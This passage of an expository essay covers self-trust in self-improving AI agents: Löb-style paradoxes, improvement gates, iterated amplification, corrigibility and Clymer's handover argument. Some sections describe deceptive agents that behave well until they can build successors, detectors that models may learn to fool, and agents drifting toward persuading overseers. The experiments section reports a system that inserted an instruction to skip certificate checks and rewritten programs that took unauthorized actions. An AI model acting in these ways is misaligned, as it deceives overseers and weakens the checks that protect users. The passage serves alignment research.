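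The paradox can arise even when every theory involved is consistent. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff constructed an infinite sequence of consistent theories, each of which proves that everything the next one proves is true. If the agent at step n uses theory n, every agent can prove that the button will get pressed, and every agent waits. This never leads to a contradiction, because no finite period of waiting refutes "the button gets pressed at some step", but the statement is false. Fallenstein (2013), in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, notes that these theories are consistent but unsound, meaning that they prove some false statements. Fallenstein and Soares report that a probabilistic system designed to avoid the obstacle has almost the same problem.

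An obvious reply is that the agent's argument is a bad induction. It shows that if a later agent ensures that the button gets pressed, so does the current one, but it has no base case. Waiting, like delegating in the endless chain of identical handovers, doesn't lower any rank in a well-founded order. The button would get pressed if each wait lowered a counter and the agent had to press at 0, or if the world lasted for a known, finite number of steps. Since real machines can't wait forever, one could conclude that there is no problem to solve.

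Researchers who take the paradox seriously answer that a person sees immediately, even in an infinite setting, that always waiting will fail. They argue that a formal system that does not reach this conclusion has not captured how people reason about such cases, which makes it harder to trust the system in other cases. They agree that it is easy to build an agent that presses the button, but hard to build one that also trusts its successors.

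Discounting also avoids this problem. If each step of delay halves the value of pressing, waiting is worth at most half as much as pressing now, so the agent presses. But not every goal should lose value with time. For example, if we want a good civilization to last indefinitely, it is not clear that lasting any finite number of steps would be almost as good.

The reply about well-founded orders correctly identifies the flaw in the argument. Its practical drawback is that someone has to choose a counter or a deadline. If the goal is "the button gets pressed within 1,000 steps", an agent with a sound theory can wait until the last step, but at that step it can't prove that waiting is acceptable, so it presses the button.

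### Theories that get weaker with each rewrite

The simplest way to make the step case succeed is to give each successor a weaker theory. Fallenstein and Soares describe a series in which T₀ is ZFC and each Tₙ₊₁ adds reflection for Tₙ. An agent using T₇ can approve a successor using T₆, which can approve one using T₅, and so on. After seven rewrites, the agent is using T₀ and can't justify another rewrite in this way. All the theories are consistent if ZFC is consistent with the existence of a strongly inaccessible cardinal, a kind of very large infinite set.

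The theory's number counts how many rewrites remain, which rules out endless procrastination but also limits how long the chain of successors can be. An agent that starts from T₁,₀₀₀,₀₀₀ can make a million rewrites. A theory that combines all the Tₙ would let the agent choose any finite number at its first rewrite, but the chain would still have to end.

It is also strange for an agent to accept a weaker theory each time it improves itself. *AGI and the Knight-Darwin Law* (Alexander, 2020) argues that something like this is unavoidable for one idealized type of intelligence. Under the paper's assumptions, an AI can't create a more intelligent one without outside help.

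### An endless sequence that can be trusted about safety

Fallenstein reports a different sequence, developed with Paul Christiano, that never ends and contains only sound theories. Theory Tₙ consists of PA and one extra axiom:

If n is not the code number of a proof of 0 = 1 in ZFC, then Tₙ₊₁ is consistent.

For any particular n, a calculation can confirm that n is not such a code number, provided that ZFC is consistent. Tₙ therefore proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent.

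Each theory refers to the next, so it is not obvious that any of them is consistent. The proof starts by supposing, inside ZFC, that ZFC is inconsistent:

1. Some smallest n is then the code number of a proof of 0 = 1. The extra axiom of Tₙ says nothing in this case, so Tₙ proves the same things as PA. Tₙ₋₁ adds that PA is consistent, Tₙ₋₂ adds that this larger theory is consistent, and so on up to T₀. ZFC proves that all such theories are consistent.
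2. So ZFC proves "if ZFC is inconsistent, then T₀ is consistent". This is equivalent to "if T₀ is inconsistent, then ZFC is consistent".
3. Now suppose that T₀ really were inconsistent. ZFC could check the contradiction, and by line 2 it would prove its own consistency. ZFC would then be inconsistent. So if ZFC is consistent, T₀ is too.
4. If Tₙ is consistent, so is Tₙ₊₁. Otherwise Tₙ would prove both that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent and, by checking the contradiction, that it isn't. By induction, every theory in the sequence is consistent.

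The theories are also sound, because the one axiom that each adds to PA is true.

An agent can trust its successor's safety proofs if it knows that the successor's theory is consistent. Suppose Tₙ₊₁ proves "at every step t, total spending is at most 100 dollars". If this were false, spending would exceed 100 dollars at some step, and PA could prove that by calculating the run up to that step, assuming that a program can simulate the agent and its environment. Tₙ₊₁ contains PA, so it would also prove that the claim is false, which would make it inconsistent. Since Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent, Tₙ can prove that the claim is true.

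The same argument works for any claim of the form "C(t) holds for every time t", where C(t) is a condition that a program can check in a known amount of time. Such claims are safety properties, and Fallenstein and Soares give the example of an AI that does not destroy the world up to time t.

"The button gets pressed at some step" is a liveness property. If it is false, no single step proves it false, so Tₙ₊₁ could be consistent and still wrong about the button. An agent that knows only that its successor's theory is consistent therefore can't use this argument to justify waiting.

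Many goals about rewards can be written in the required form if later rewards count for less. Fallenstein and Soares start with the claim that an action earns at least as much in total as the default. They replace it with the claim that, for every pair of times t and t′, the action's reward up to t plus the most it could still earn afterward is at least the default's reward up to t′. A program can check this for any given pair if the rewards and discounts are fractions it can compute.

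The theories in this sequence get weaker, because Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent and Tₙ₊₁ can't prove its own consistency. But their ordinals can't keep falling forever, so from some point on all the theories have the same ordinal. Fallenstein concludes that an agent starting from that point could have an arbitrarily long line of successors of similar mathematical strength.

Each Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent, but PA can't prove the general statement that this holds for every n. *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies* (Łełyk and Walsh, 2025) records a theorem that the same limit applies to every sequence of consistent extensions of PA that a program can list. To certify the whole chain at once, an owner needs an assumption beyond PA, which here is that ZFC is consistent.

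Łełyk and Walsh also describe how much further such trust can go. The table covers endless sequences of theories that a program can list, where each theory is right about all claims of a certain form and proves that the next theory is also right about them.

| Form of the claim | Example | Does such a sequence exist? |
|---|---|---|
| At every time | Spending never exceeds 100 dollars | Yes |
| At some time | The button gets pressed | Yes |
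| For every task, at some time | Every task returns | Yes |
| From some time on, always | After some step, the agent makes no more payments | No |

The button has a "yes" in the table because the paradox can't occur with these theories, since none of them proves a false claim of this form. Suppose each agent searches for a limited time for a proof that the button will get pressed, and presses it if it finds none. If they all waited, the first agent would have proved, falsely, that the button would get pressed. So some agent must press it.

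These results show only that the sequences exist. The known examples generally depend on self-reference or other special tricks, and a sequence of natural theories is hard to find. For claims in the last row, Łełyk and Walsh construct sequences that no program can list, which would be of little use to an actual agent. Full reflection is also possible along a listable sequence, but only with unsound theories, like those of Yudkowsky and Herreshoff.

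### Replacing proof with assertibility or belief

Weaver keeps a single theory but changes what an agent may act on. He adds a predicate, "assertible", for statements that have a perfect rational justification. Under one axiom, if A is true, then A is assertible. Under another, if A(n) is assertible for every n, then the general claim "for every n, A(n)" is assertible. The extended theory proves that all its theorems are assertible and that its own consistency is assertible.

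This doesn't contradict Gödel's theorem, because the theory proves only that its consistency is assertible, not that it is consistent. It has no axiom saying "if A is assertible, then A", and adding one for every A would make it inconsistent. Suppose a statement L says of itself that it is not assertible. The theory proves that L is false. If assertible statements had to be true, it would follow that L is not assertible, which is what L says, so L would also be true. For the same reason, the theory can't assume that every statement is either assertible or not assertible. Weaver's earlier systems had a weaker rule, which lets one conclude A only after proving that A is assertible. He leaves it out here because it complicates the theorem about soundness.

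The owner therefore has to let the agent act on "A is assertible" instead of A. This is less risky than it sounds, because Weaver proves that if the original theory is sound, the extended one never proves that a false statement of arithmetic is assertible, assertibly assertible, or the same with more levels. But a chain of successors adds levels, since if a successor has proved "A is assertible", its predecessor can conclude only that "A is assertible" is itself assertible.

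Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, looks for a way out in the logic of knowledge and belief. Löb's theorem holds for an agent's beliefs under four conditions:

- The agent can form beliefs about statements that refer to themselves.
- If it believes A and believes that A implies B, it believes B.
- If it believes A, it believes that it believes A.
- It believes everything that the logic proves.

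The standard logics of belief and knowledge satisfy the last three. Ahrenbach argues that they should also allow self-referential statements, since people can think about them. But these logics assume that beliefs are consistent, or that whatever an agent knows is true. Either assumption, combined with Löb's theorem, leads to a contradiction. Ahrenbach therefore proposes two logics with weaker axioms that avoid the theorem.

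The drawback is that the agent loses some ability to reason about its own beliefs. This may be reasonable for a model of human belief, since people don't always know what they believe. It is harder to apply to agents that act on formal proofs. Any theory that contains PA can check its own proofs and has self-referential statements, so it satisfies all the conditions of Löb's theorem.

### Trust based on expected value

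An agent that weighs probabilities can trust its successor without proving it right, as long as it expects that changing the successor would not improve the result. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) says that an agent trusts a later agent if, given the chance, it would not prefer to modify that agent. A set of properties "tiles" if earlier agents trust later ones in this way, so that the properties repeat over time. Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not apply to probabilistic reasoning, but he did not prove that any agent that reasons this way tiles.

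Some agents fail for reasons unrelated to Löb's theorem. Suppose a perfect predictor flips a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for 10 dollars. If it lands tails, the predictor pays 100 dollars, but only to an agent that would have paid after heads. Before the flip, being an agent that pays is worth 45 dollars on average. But an agent that considers only its current situation will refuse to pay after seeing heads, so before the flip it would rewrite itself into one that pays, if it could.

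Demski and colleagues study updateless decision theory, in which the agent chooses what it would have wanted to commit to before it learned anything. In one version, the agent chooses its whole policy at once. If the outcome depends only on the agent's behavior, and not on how it computes its choices, then for every policy that involves rewriting itself, an equally good policy produces the same behavior without rewriting. So the agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself. But this is hardly trust, because a single decision settles everything in advance. A realistic agent can't work out all its future choices beforehand.

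In the other version, the agent chooses one action at a time and may fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it has to choose between a green and a red button twice, and doesn't remember its first choice when it makes the second. It gets 10 dollars for choosing green both times, 5 dollars for choosing red both times, and nothing otherwise. It chooses red if it thinks the chance that its other choice is green is below one third. Such an agent could gain from rewriting itself.

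Demski and colleagues prove that an agent of this kind never strictly prefers a rewrite under five assumptions:

- **Limited self-modification.** A rewrite changes the agent's response to exactly one other observation and can't cause further rewrites.
- **Fairness.** Forcing a later choice by a rewrite has the same value as making that choice without one.
- **Coordination.** The later choice that is best on its own is also part of the best combination of choices.
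- **Knowledge of the decision procedure.** The agent is certain that it will keep using the same decision rule.
- **Faith in its later choice.** The agent expects the choice that its rule will select to be worth at least as much as the best specific choice it can evaluate now.

Fairness implies that a rewrite is worth no more than the best combination of a present action and a specific later choice. The assumption about faith implies that this combination is worth no more than acting now and leaving the later choice to the rule. The assumptions about coordination and the decision procedure imply that the later choice will be the one the rule selects anyway, so the agent gains nothing by forcing it.

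The agent has to know how good its later choice will be, but it doesn't have to predict what that choice will be. This improves on the version that chooses everything at once. Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. They also note that the agent's probabilities have to describe themselves, which raises further problems. They call their results mathematical sketches.

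*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* weakens the assumption about faith. If the agent undervalues its later choice by at most ε, then rewriting itself can look at most ε better than leaving itself alone. These errors could add up over a chain of decisions, though, so the agent's estimates would have to improve as it learns.

Even with perfect estimates, the theorem shows only that a rewrite never looks strictly better than the current program. An agent that considers the two equally good might still choose the rewrite. To guarantee that it doesn't, the owner would have to add a rule that the agent keeps its current program in a tie.

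### No gate accepts exactly the improvements

An ideal automatic gate for successors would compare a new program with the current one and accept every real improvement and nothing else. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Self-Improvement Problem* that no gate that always reaches a decision can do this, even with a very simple measure of improvement in which a program scores 1 if it eventually outputs 1 on a fixed input, and 0 otherwise.

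Suppose the current program outputs 0 and so scores 0. The new program runs the gate on itself, then outputs 0 if the gate accepts it and 1 if the gate rejects it. The gate is wrong in both cases, since it either accepts a program that is no better or rejects an improvement.

Moser and colleagues show that several obvious changes do not help:

- It is also impossible to search a list of proposals and always return some improvement if the list contains one.
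- A gate that makes random choices can't achieve an error rate of at most one third on every pair of programs.
- Hiding the gate's code makes the bad candidate harder to find, but the candidate still exists.

The theorem does not cover gates that consult a human, because a human is not a program that always halts with a computable answer.

A gate should accept every good update and no bad ones. Accepting everything meets only the first condition, and rejecting everything meets only the second. A more useful gate accepts an update only with a proof that it is an improvement. If the proof system is sound, this gate never accepts a bad update, but Moser and colleagues show that it misses infinitely many good ones. A program could list every update the gate accepts by going through all possible proofs. No program can list exactly the real improvements, because that would require recognizing every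 program that never outputs 1, including those that run forever. If the gate missed only finitely many improvements, adding them to the list of accepted updates would produce this impossible list.

A gate that checks proofs can stop an unsafe program from ever taking over, but it will sometimes keep the old program when a better one is available. An owner who mainly wants safety can tolerate that.

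Time limits make a complete gate possible, but only for a different score. Suppose the gate gives each program T steps on the test and considers at most a fixed number of candidates, each of which must also be generated within a time limit. The gate can then run every candidate and will find an improvement if there is one. The program that runs the gate on itself is no longer a problem, because the gate takes more than T steps, so the program runs out of time and scores 0.

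Moser and colleagues construct a chain of programs in which the bounded score rises at every update while the true score falls. Suppose the starting program solves all 100 tasks, but too slowly for the time limit. Its bounded score is 0 and its true score is 100. Each update makes the program fast enough on one task but causes it to fail on another. The bounded score rises by one, so the gate accepts the update. After 50 updates, both scores are 50.

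By induction, every accepted update raises the bounded score, but the true score can still fall, even though no program in this chain tries to deceive the gate. Moser and colleagues suggest occasionally running the tests with a longer time limit, which would reveal the loss. They leave open how fast the true score could fall if the programs adapted to the schedule of these longer tests.

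## Whether alignment itself can be passed on by induction

An AI is aligned, roughly, if it acts in the interests of the people it works for. Several researchers have argued that alignment could pass from one AI to the next by induction, with each aligned agent training and checking a more capable successor. The difficulty is that alignment is much harder to define than a spending limit. Löb's theorem is not the obstacle here, because these arguments don't require a formal proof that a successor is right.

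### Iterated amplification

Christiano's version of the argument starts from a tradeoff that Ajeya Cotra explains in *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*. An AI that only imitates people is fairly safe but can't do much more than they can. One that learns to get good results by any method may outperform people, but it will pursue whatever measure of success its trainers chose, and even a measure that is almost right could lead to disaster.

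The scheme tries to get beyond human ability using only the safer kind of training:

1. A human, H, trains an agent, A[0], to do a job as H would do it. Cotra's example is the job of a personal assistant.
2. H then works with many copies of A[0], which are no more skilled than H but much faster. One copy schedules meetings, another orders lunch, a third balances the client's budget, and H combines the results. This step is called amplification. The team makes better decisions than H alone, but it is slow and expensive.
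3. The team trains a new agent, A[1], to reach the same decisions quickly. This step is called distillation.
4. H works with copies of A[1] to train A[2], and so on. In general, A[n + 1] = Distill(Amplify(H, A[n])).

The induction goes as follows:

- **Property.** A[n] is aligned with H.
- **Base case.** A[0] is aligned because it learned by imitating H.
- **Step case.** Suppose A[n] is aligned. If amplification preserves alignment, the team of H and copies of A[n] is aligned. If distillation preserves it too, so is A[n + 1].

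Amplification raises capability and distillation lowers it slightly, so the team that trains an agent is always more capable than that agent and never has to judge something smarter than itself.

In 2017, Christiano estimated that this strategy had perhaps a 50 percent chance of eventually working for one important type of AI training. He noted that nobody had yet made the two halves of the step case precise and that the probability of failure might grow exponentially along the chain unless amplification also made agents more reliable.

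He also considered a version that needs fewer resources, in which a single agent helps to set the rewards from which it learns. This can be circular, because if the agent manipulates its rewards, the new rewards may favor more manipulation. Occasionally using an older copy of the agent as the overseer would partly restore the ordering that the induction needs.

### An agent that behaves well because it is weak

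In *Problems with Amplification/Distillation*, Armstrong objects that an agent is aligned only for certain tasks and with certain powers. A spam filter, for example, is aligned as long as it can't influence who sends or receives messages.

Let T[n] be the tasks that A[n] will attempt and P[n] the courses of action open to it. Armstrong accepts that some process could probably guarantee that if A[n] is aligned on T[n] with the options P[n], then A[n + 1] is aligned on those same tasks with those same options. But A[n + 1] will get harder tasks, T[n + 1], and more options, P[n + 1]. The guarantee doesn't cover these, so the next step of the induction can't begin.

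An agent without access to money never exceeds its budget, for instance, but the owner can't infer from this how a successor with a credit card would behave. A reader of a later post by Armstrong gave another example, of an AI whose energy use rises tenfold with each generation. If it started at one watt, nobody would object for several generations, but after ten it would use 10 gigawatts, about as much as ten large nuclear reactors produce.

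Armstrong described the disagreement in that September 2018 post. Christiano had confirmed that he meant a stronger property, under which an aligned agent takes no unaligned actions and also judges more capable agents in a way that preserves alignment. This includes preserving those agents' ability to preserve alignment in turn, and so on.

We can make "and so on" precise with levels. An agent has level 0 if it acts well with the powers it has. It has level k + 1 if it acts well and approves only successors that have level k. An agent with Christiano's property has every level. The step case follows immediately, because an agent with every level has level k + 1 for every k, so any successor it approves has level k for every k.

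This moves the whole difficulty to the base case. Testing A[0] on its own work gives evidence only about level 0. If A[0] chooses a successor that then works well, that is some evidence about level 1. To guarantee that the last agent in a chain of 20 successors acts well, A[0] must be at level 20, and it is hard to see how anyone could test that directly.

Armstrong expected any proposed property to have one of four outcomes:

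1. It does not survive the step case.
2. It already contains everything we want from a friendly AI. The induction works, but it adds nothing, because someone had to solve the whole problem for A[0].
3. It survives the step case and is not trivial, but it is too narrow to make an AI friendly.
4. It survives and leads to a friendly AI, but only one or two steps are needed.

He thought the first three more likely. "Total spending never exceeds 100 dollars" illustrates the third, since an agent can do great harm without spending anything. He imagined a few more capable agents solving particular remaining problems under tight constraints in the fourth.

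### Agents that defer to humans

One reply to Armstrong was that the four outcomes seem exhaustive only if each agent pursues a definite goal. An early agent could instead want to help people, know that it doesn't know how, and so ask them and defer to their answers. Its successors might not learn what people value until many steps later. The induction would then be useful, because the property it preserves is much simpler than a complete account of human values.

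Christiano had argued for such a property in *Corrigibility* (2017). He calls an AI corrigible if it helps people find and correct its mistakes, keeps them informed and in control, and makes sure that their AI systems continue to do so. A corrigible agent that is slightly wrong about what its overseers want would still prefer a successor with a better idea, since it knows that the overseers would prefer that too, whereas an ordinary agent with a slightly wrong goal would build successors with the same goal. Christiano concludes that his inductive argument should have been about corrigibility.

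If he is right, errors don't simply add up. Suppose we could measure an agent's error as a number, and each generation removes half of the error it inherits and adds at most 1 of its own. If the first agent's error is at most 2, the next generation's is at most 2/2 + 1 = 2, and by induction no later generation's error exceeds 2. Without correction, the error could reach 100 after 100 generations.

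But suppose that correction works only while the error is at most 3. If an agent with an error of 2 makes a mistake of 2.1, its successor has an error of 3.1, and correction no longer works from then on. The invariant therefore needs a limit on the mistakes of every generation, including those far more capable than any people have tested. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that correction keeps working: if an agent's changes to itself keep widening the range of behavior it could learn, a finite set of corrections may no longer generalize.

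Yudkowsky worries that an AI could seem corrigible while it is less intelligent than people, then apply the same principle in extreme ways once it is smarter. Christiano answers that corrigibility would shape how the AI reasons, rather than being a rule for it to reconsider later. He accepts that learned corrigibility could fail in unfamiliar situations, as anything learned can. In *Prize for probable problems*, he adds that corrigibility might be incoherent (a failure of the definition), too hard to learn (a failure of the base case), or not preserved by amplification (a failure of the step case).

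Armstrong describes how amplification could fail even with well-meaning agents. Suppose H asks many copies of A[n] for a plan and stops at the first one that H likes. Distillation then trains A[n + 1] to produce, as fast as possible, plans that H likes. After a few rounds, the agents may be experts at persuading H, although nobody intended this. H would have trouble noticing, because by then H depends on the agents' summaries, and carefully selected true statements can mislead.

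### Clymer's argument for handing over safety research

In 2025, the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer used a similar induction to argue that developers could hand AI safety research over to AI agents. He compares this only with keeping human researchers in charge. The agents should be more capable than the people they replace, which tests can show fairly easily, and at least as trustworthy, which is harder to show. The research might amount to years of human work, and developers can't feasibly test agents on many tasks of that length.

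Clymer's solution is for the agents to keep testing one another as their tasks become harder:

- **Property.** At time N, the agents maintain their own safety at least as well as humans would if they were still overseeing the work.
- **Base case.** At the start, the agents behave as safely as human researchers and are not hiding bad intentions. They also tend to go wrong in different circumstances, so that some can notice when others fail.
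- **Step case.** If the property holds at time N, it holds at time N + 1, because behaving safely includes trying to stay safe.

The third part of the base case, that the agents differ from one another, matters because one persuasive idea could change every copy of a model at once. This concern is realistic, since Vaid's agents copied each other's cheating. Clymer requires these differences only at the start, but a proof would have to include them in the invariant. Otherwise, the agents could become more alike as they train successors on each other's work, and the step case would no longer be justified.

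The conclusion is also only relative to human oversight. If that oversight would have failed too, the property can hold while safety collapses. To explain why safety might not collapse, Clymer compares alignment to a ball in a bowl. Each new kind of task gives the ball a small push, and it rolls back as the agents find and repair the damage. A hard enough push would send it over the edge. Clymer says he doesn't know whether the comparison holds in practice, but the agents could study this as well as human researchers could.

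To make the steps concrete, he imagines an AI that faithfully simulates a good researcher working for three months. That AI helps create a simulation of six months' work, which helps create one of twelve months, and so on. Twelve doublings extend the simulated work past a thousand years. With so few steps, small errors have little room to accumulate, but each step has to cover a large change, doubling the length of the work.

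Clymer suggests a second induction as a backup. At each stage, the agents test whether their safeguards would stop a misbehaving agent, including one that tried to sabotage the next round of tests. If a test fails, developers pause the work. He considers this approach brittle, but unlike with the argument about alignment, someone would find out if the step case failed.

### Replies to Clymer

**The first human judgment may be wrong.** Yudkowsky asked how people who can't tell good arguments about alignment from bad ones could train an AI that can. His example was a foundation whose judges always give prizes to reassuring essays about AI risk. An AI trained on their verdicts would learn to reassure them.

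Clymer answered that the AI should learn how careful people change their minds in response to new evidence, rather than the opinions they hold today. Judges could then check whether the AI responds reasonably to evidence. This helps if people can recognize good reasoning on questions whose answers they can't judge. Clymer agreed that naive training on current opinions would be much worse than giving humans more time, and thought most of the disagreement was about the final stage of training, on tasks that are hard to check.

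*Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) raises an objection to the base case. If people fully automate alignment research, building the automated researcher is the last alignment work they do, and everything afterward depends on whether they got it right. Conitzer doubts they could do this well, partly because recent AI models have failed in ways he is not sure anyone clearly anticipated. He mentions faithful simulations of people as a possible exception, since these would amount to further human input. But a simulation that is not entirely faithful relies on a learned model of people, which could itself be wrong.

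**Safe parts may not make a safe whole.** Clymer suggested that many copies of a three-month researcher could together do six months' work. A critic replied that some work has to be done in sequence, and that too little information would pass from one copy to the next. Splitting the work into very small pieces would avoid this, but combining safe pieces doesn't generally give a safe result. For example, the subagents could together leak a document even though each one's action was permitted. The critic added that the research organization Ought had tried roughly this division of labor without success.

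Clymer replied that the scheme was only an illustration. He expects agents to train their successors much as people train AI now, mainly on tasks with checkable answers. This avoids the problem of combining the pieces but gives up the main advantage of Christiano's step case, which is that the team doing the training is always more capable than the agent it trains.

An agent with concealed intentions might pass every check by behaving well until it gets the chance to build its successor. Those checks would then have been worthless, which undermines the base case and each later step of the induction. Clymer argued that such an agent would have to plan this while doing its ordinary work, and that developers might be able to detect those thoughts.

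A critic asked what developers would do next. Training the model until the detector finds nothing could produce a model that hides its plans better. Clymer suggested using one detector to check whether training against another had really worked. Someone else proposed using a detector only to reject models, and then trying a different training method. This puts less pressure on models to fool the detector, but repeated rejection still favors any model whose plans the detector misses. Clymer accepted that such work is tricky and said the main problem humans have to solve is preventing deception in the early agents. His induction therefore starts from a base case that nobody has yet established.

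**Good behavior may not carry over to new tasks, even without deception.** One reader compared the agents to a kind and honest musician put in charge of the economy who makes terrible decisions. This is close to Armstrong's objection, since "nice" means something different when the tasks change. Clymer replied that developers must separately show that agents have the skills they need, and added that agents can follow instructions to avoid obviously bad actions. The second reply works best for actions that people can list in advance, so it brings the property closer to Armstrong's third outcome.

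### Experiments on agents that change themselves

In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether safety lasts when a language model repeatedly rewrites an agent's program. The programs handled permissions, such as whether a user had consented to a publication. Each history began with a correct program, called the founder. In every generation, the model produced two new versions, usually to make the program cheaper to run, and tests helped decide which version would run next. A safe program took no unauthorized action. A fully correct one also completed all permitted work, so a program couldn't count as fully correct by refusing everything.

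In one study, three models produced 72 histories, and every program in them had to pass all the tests. After four generations, the researchers changed how permissions worked. Some programs had saved money by storing a permission and rechecking it only when a local version number changed, but under the new rules someone could withdraw the permission elsewhere without changing that number. Of the 24 programs that GPT-5.6 Sol had written, 22 now took unauthorized actions. The founding programs still worked correctly because they checked permission every time.

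The researchers then compared rules for choosing which program the model would edit and which would run. Some rules used current tests, and others relied on old results. The table shows how many of the 72 programs were unsafe at generation 10:

| Choice of program to edit | Choice of program to run | Unsafe on the updated tests | Unsafe on new combinations of events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old results | Old results | 22 | 23 |
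| Current tests | Old results | 22 | 23 |
| Old results | Current tests | 0 | 2 |
| Current tests | Current tests | 0 | 0 |

Selecting programs by old results also left failures in place in longer runs. Among 48 histories that used existing self-improvement software, the same 22 unsafe programs were still in use after 100 edits, although every affected archive contained a correct program. Selecting by current tests removed all 22 failures, but 6 of the selected programs failed on new combinations of events.

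Failures could also persist when the permission rules did not change. One common procedure keeps the current program if no new version passes. The step case is valid because, if the current program is safe, the next one is either that same program or one that passed. But once an unsafe program is running, the procedure may keep it. Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the same 42 failed programs to repair. In 6 cases for GPT and 8 for Sonnet, neither new version passed. Keeping the current program left all of these unsafe, while returning to the founder made all of them safe.

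Repairs also depended on which program was edited. With three other models, six generations of editing the failed programs left 14 of the 42 unsafe, while editing the founder instead left one unsafe. In a larger study of 12 generations, two methods ended with fully correct programs and cut running costs by more than 43 percent on average, excluding the cost of tests. One method required every program to pass the full tests from the start, and the other returned to an earlier program that passed the current tests.

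These repairs worked because an outside test decided which programs could run in each generation. If the system runs only programs that pass the current tests, and pauses when none pass, it no longer matters whether the previous program was safe. This is closer to screening each program separately than to passing alignment from one to the next. The study doesn't test Clymer's step case, in which the agents that do the checking also change, because the model that did the editing never changed and people supplied the rules and tests.

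*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Roesner and Kohno on Hyperagents, a system that can rewrite both an agent and its own method of improving that agent. The researchers added tasks involving websites with security certificates that no outside authority had confirmed. The system responded by adding a permanent instruction to skip certificate checks. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for harmless tasks, even after further rounds of improvement without the added tasks.

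This is evidence against assuming that later generations will correct inherited errors. The clean tasks probably gave the system little reason to remove the instruction. Tracking several signs of drift, as *SAHOO* (2026) proposes, might reveal such a problem, but only if one of the signs is related to it.

Stated values seem to last longer. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) let six models from 2024 and 2025 repeatedly rewrite their own system prompts, the standing instructions given to a model before each conversation. Each of the 54 runs began with an empty prompt. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always stopped on their own, usually after a few rounds, while one run of GPT-4o continued for 101 rounds. Honesty, clarity and curiosity kept appearing in the prompts of all six models, even in the longest run.

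The wording changed much more. In GPT-4o's improvement runs, about 30 percent of the distinct words in a typical prompt were new each time. One rewrite that the model described as a remarkable evolution mostly swapped adjectives, for example changing "Enhanced" to "Unbounded".

Stroganov points out that the study measured what the prompts contained, not whether the models behaved accordingly. The same model wrote every prompt in a run, so the values may have come from its training each time rather than from the previous prompt. To test whether alignment passes from one agent to the next, an experiment would have to change the model itself and check how each new model behaves and which successors it approves. According to Pu and colleagues, studies of systems that reuse their own improvement methods have so far focused more on gains in ability than on whether safety constraints last and people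 can still intervene.
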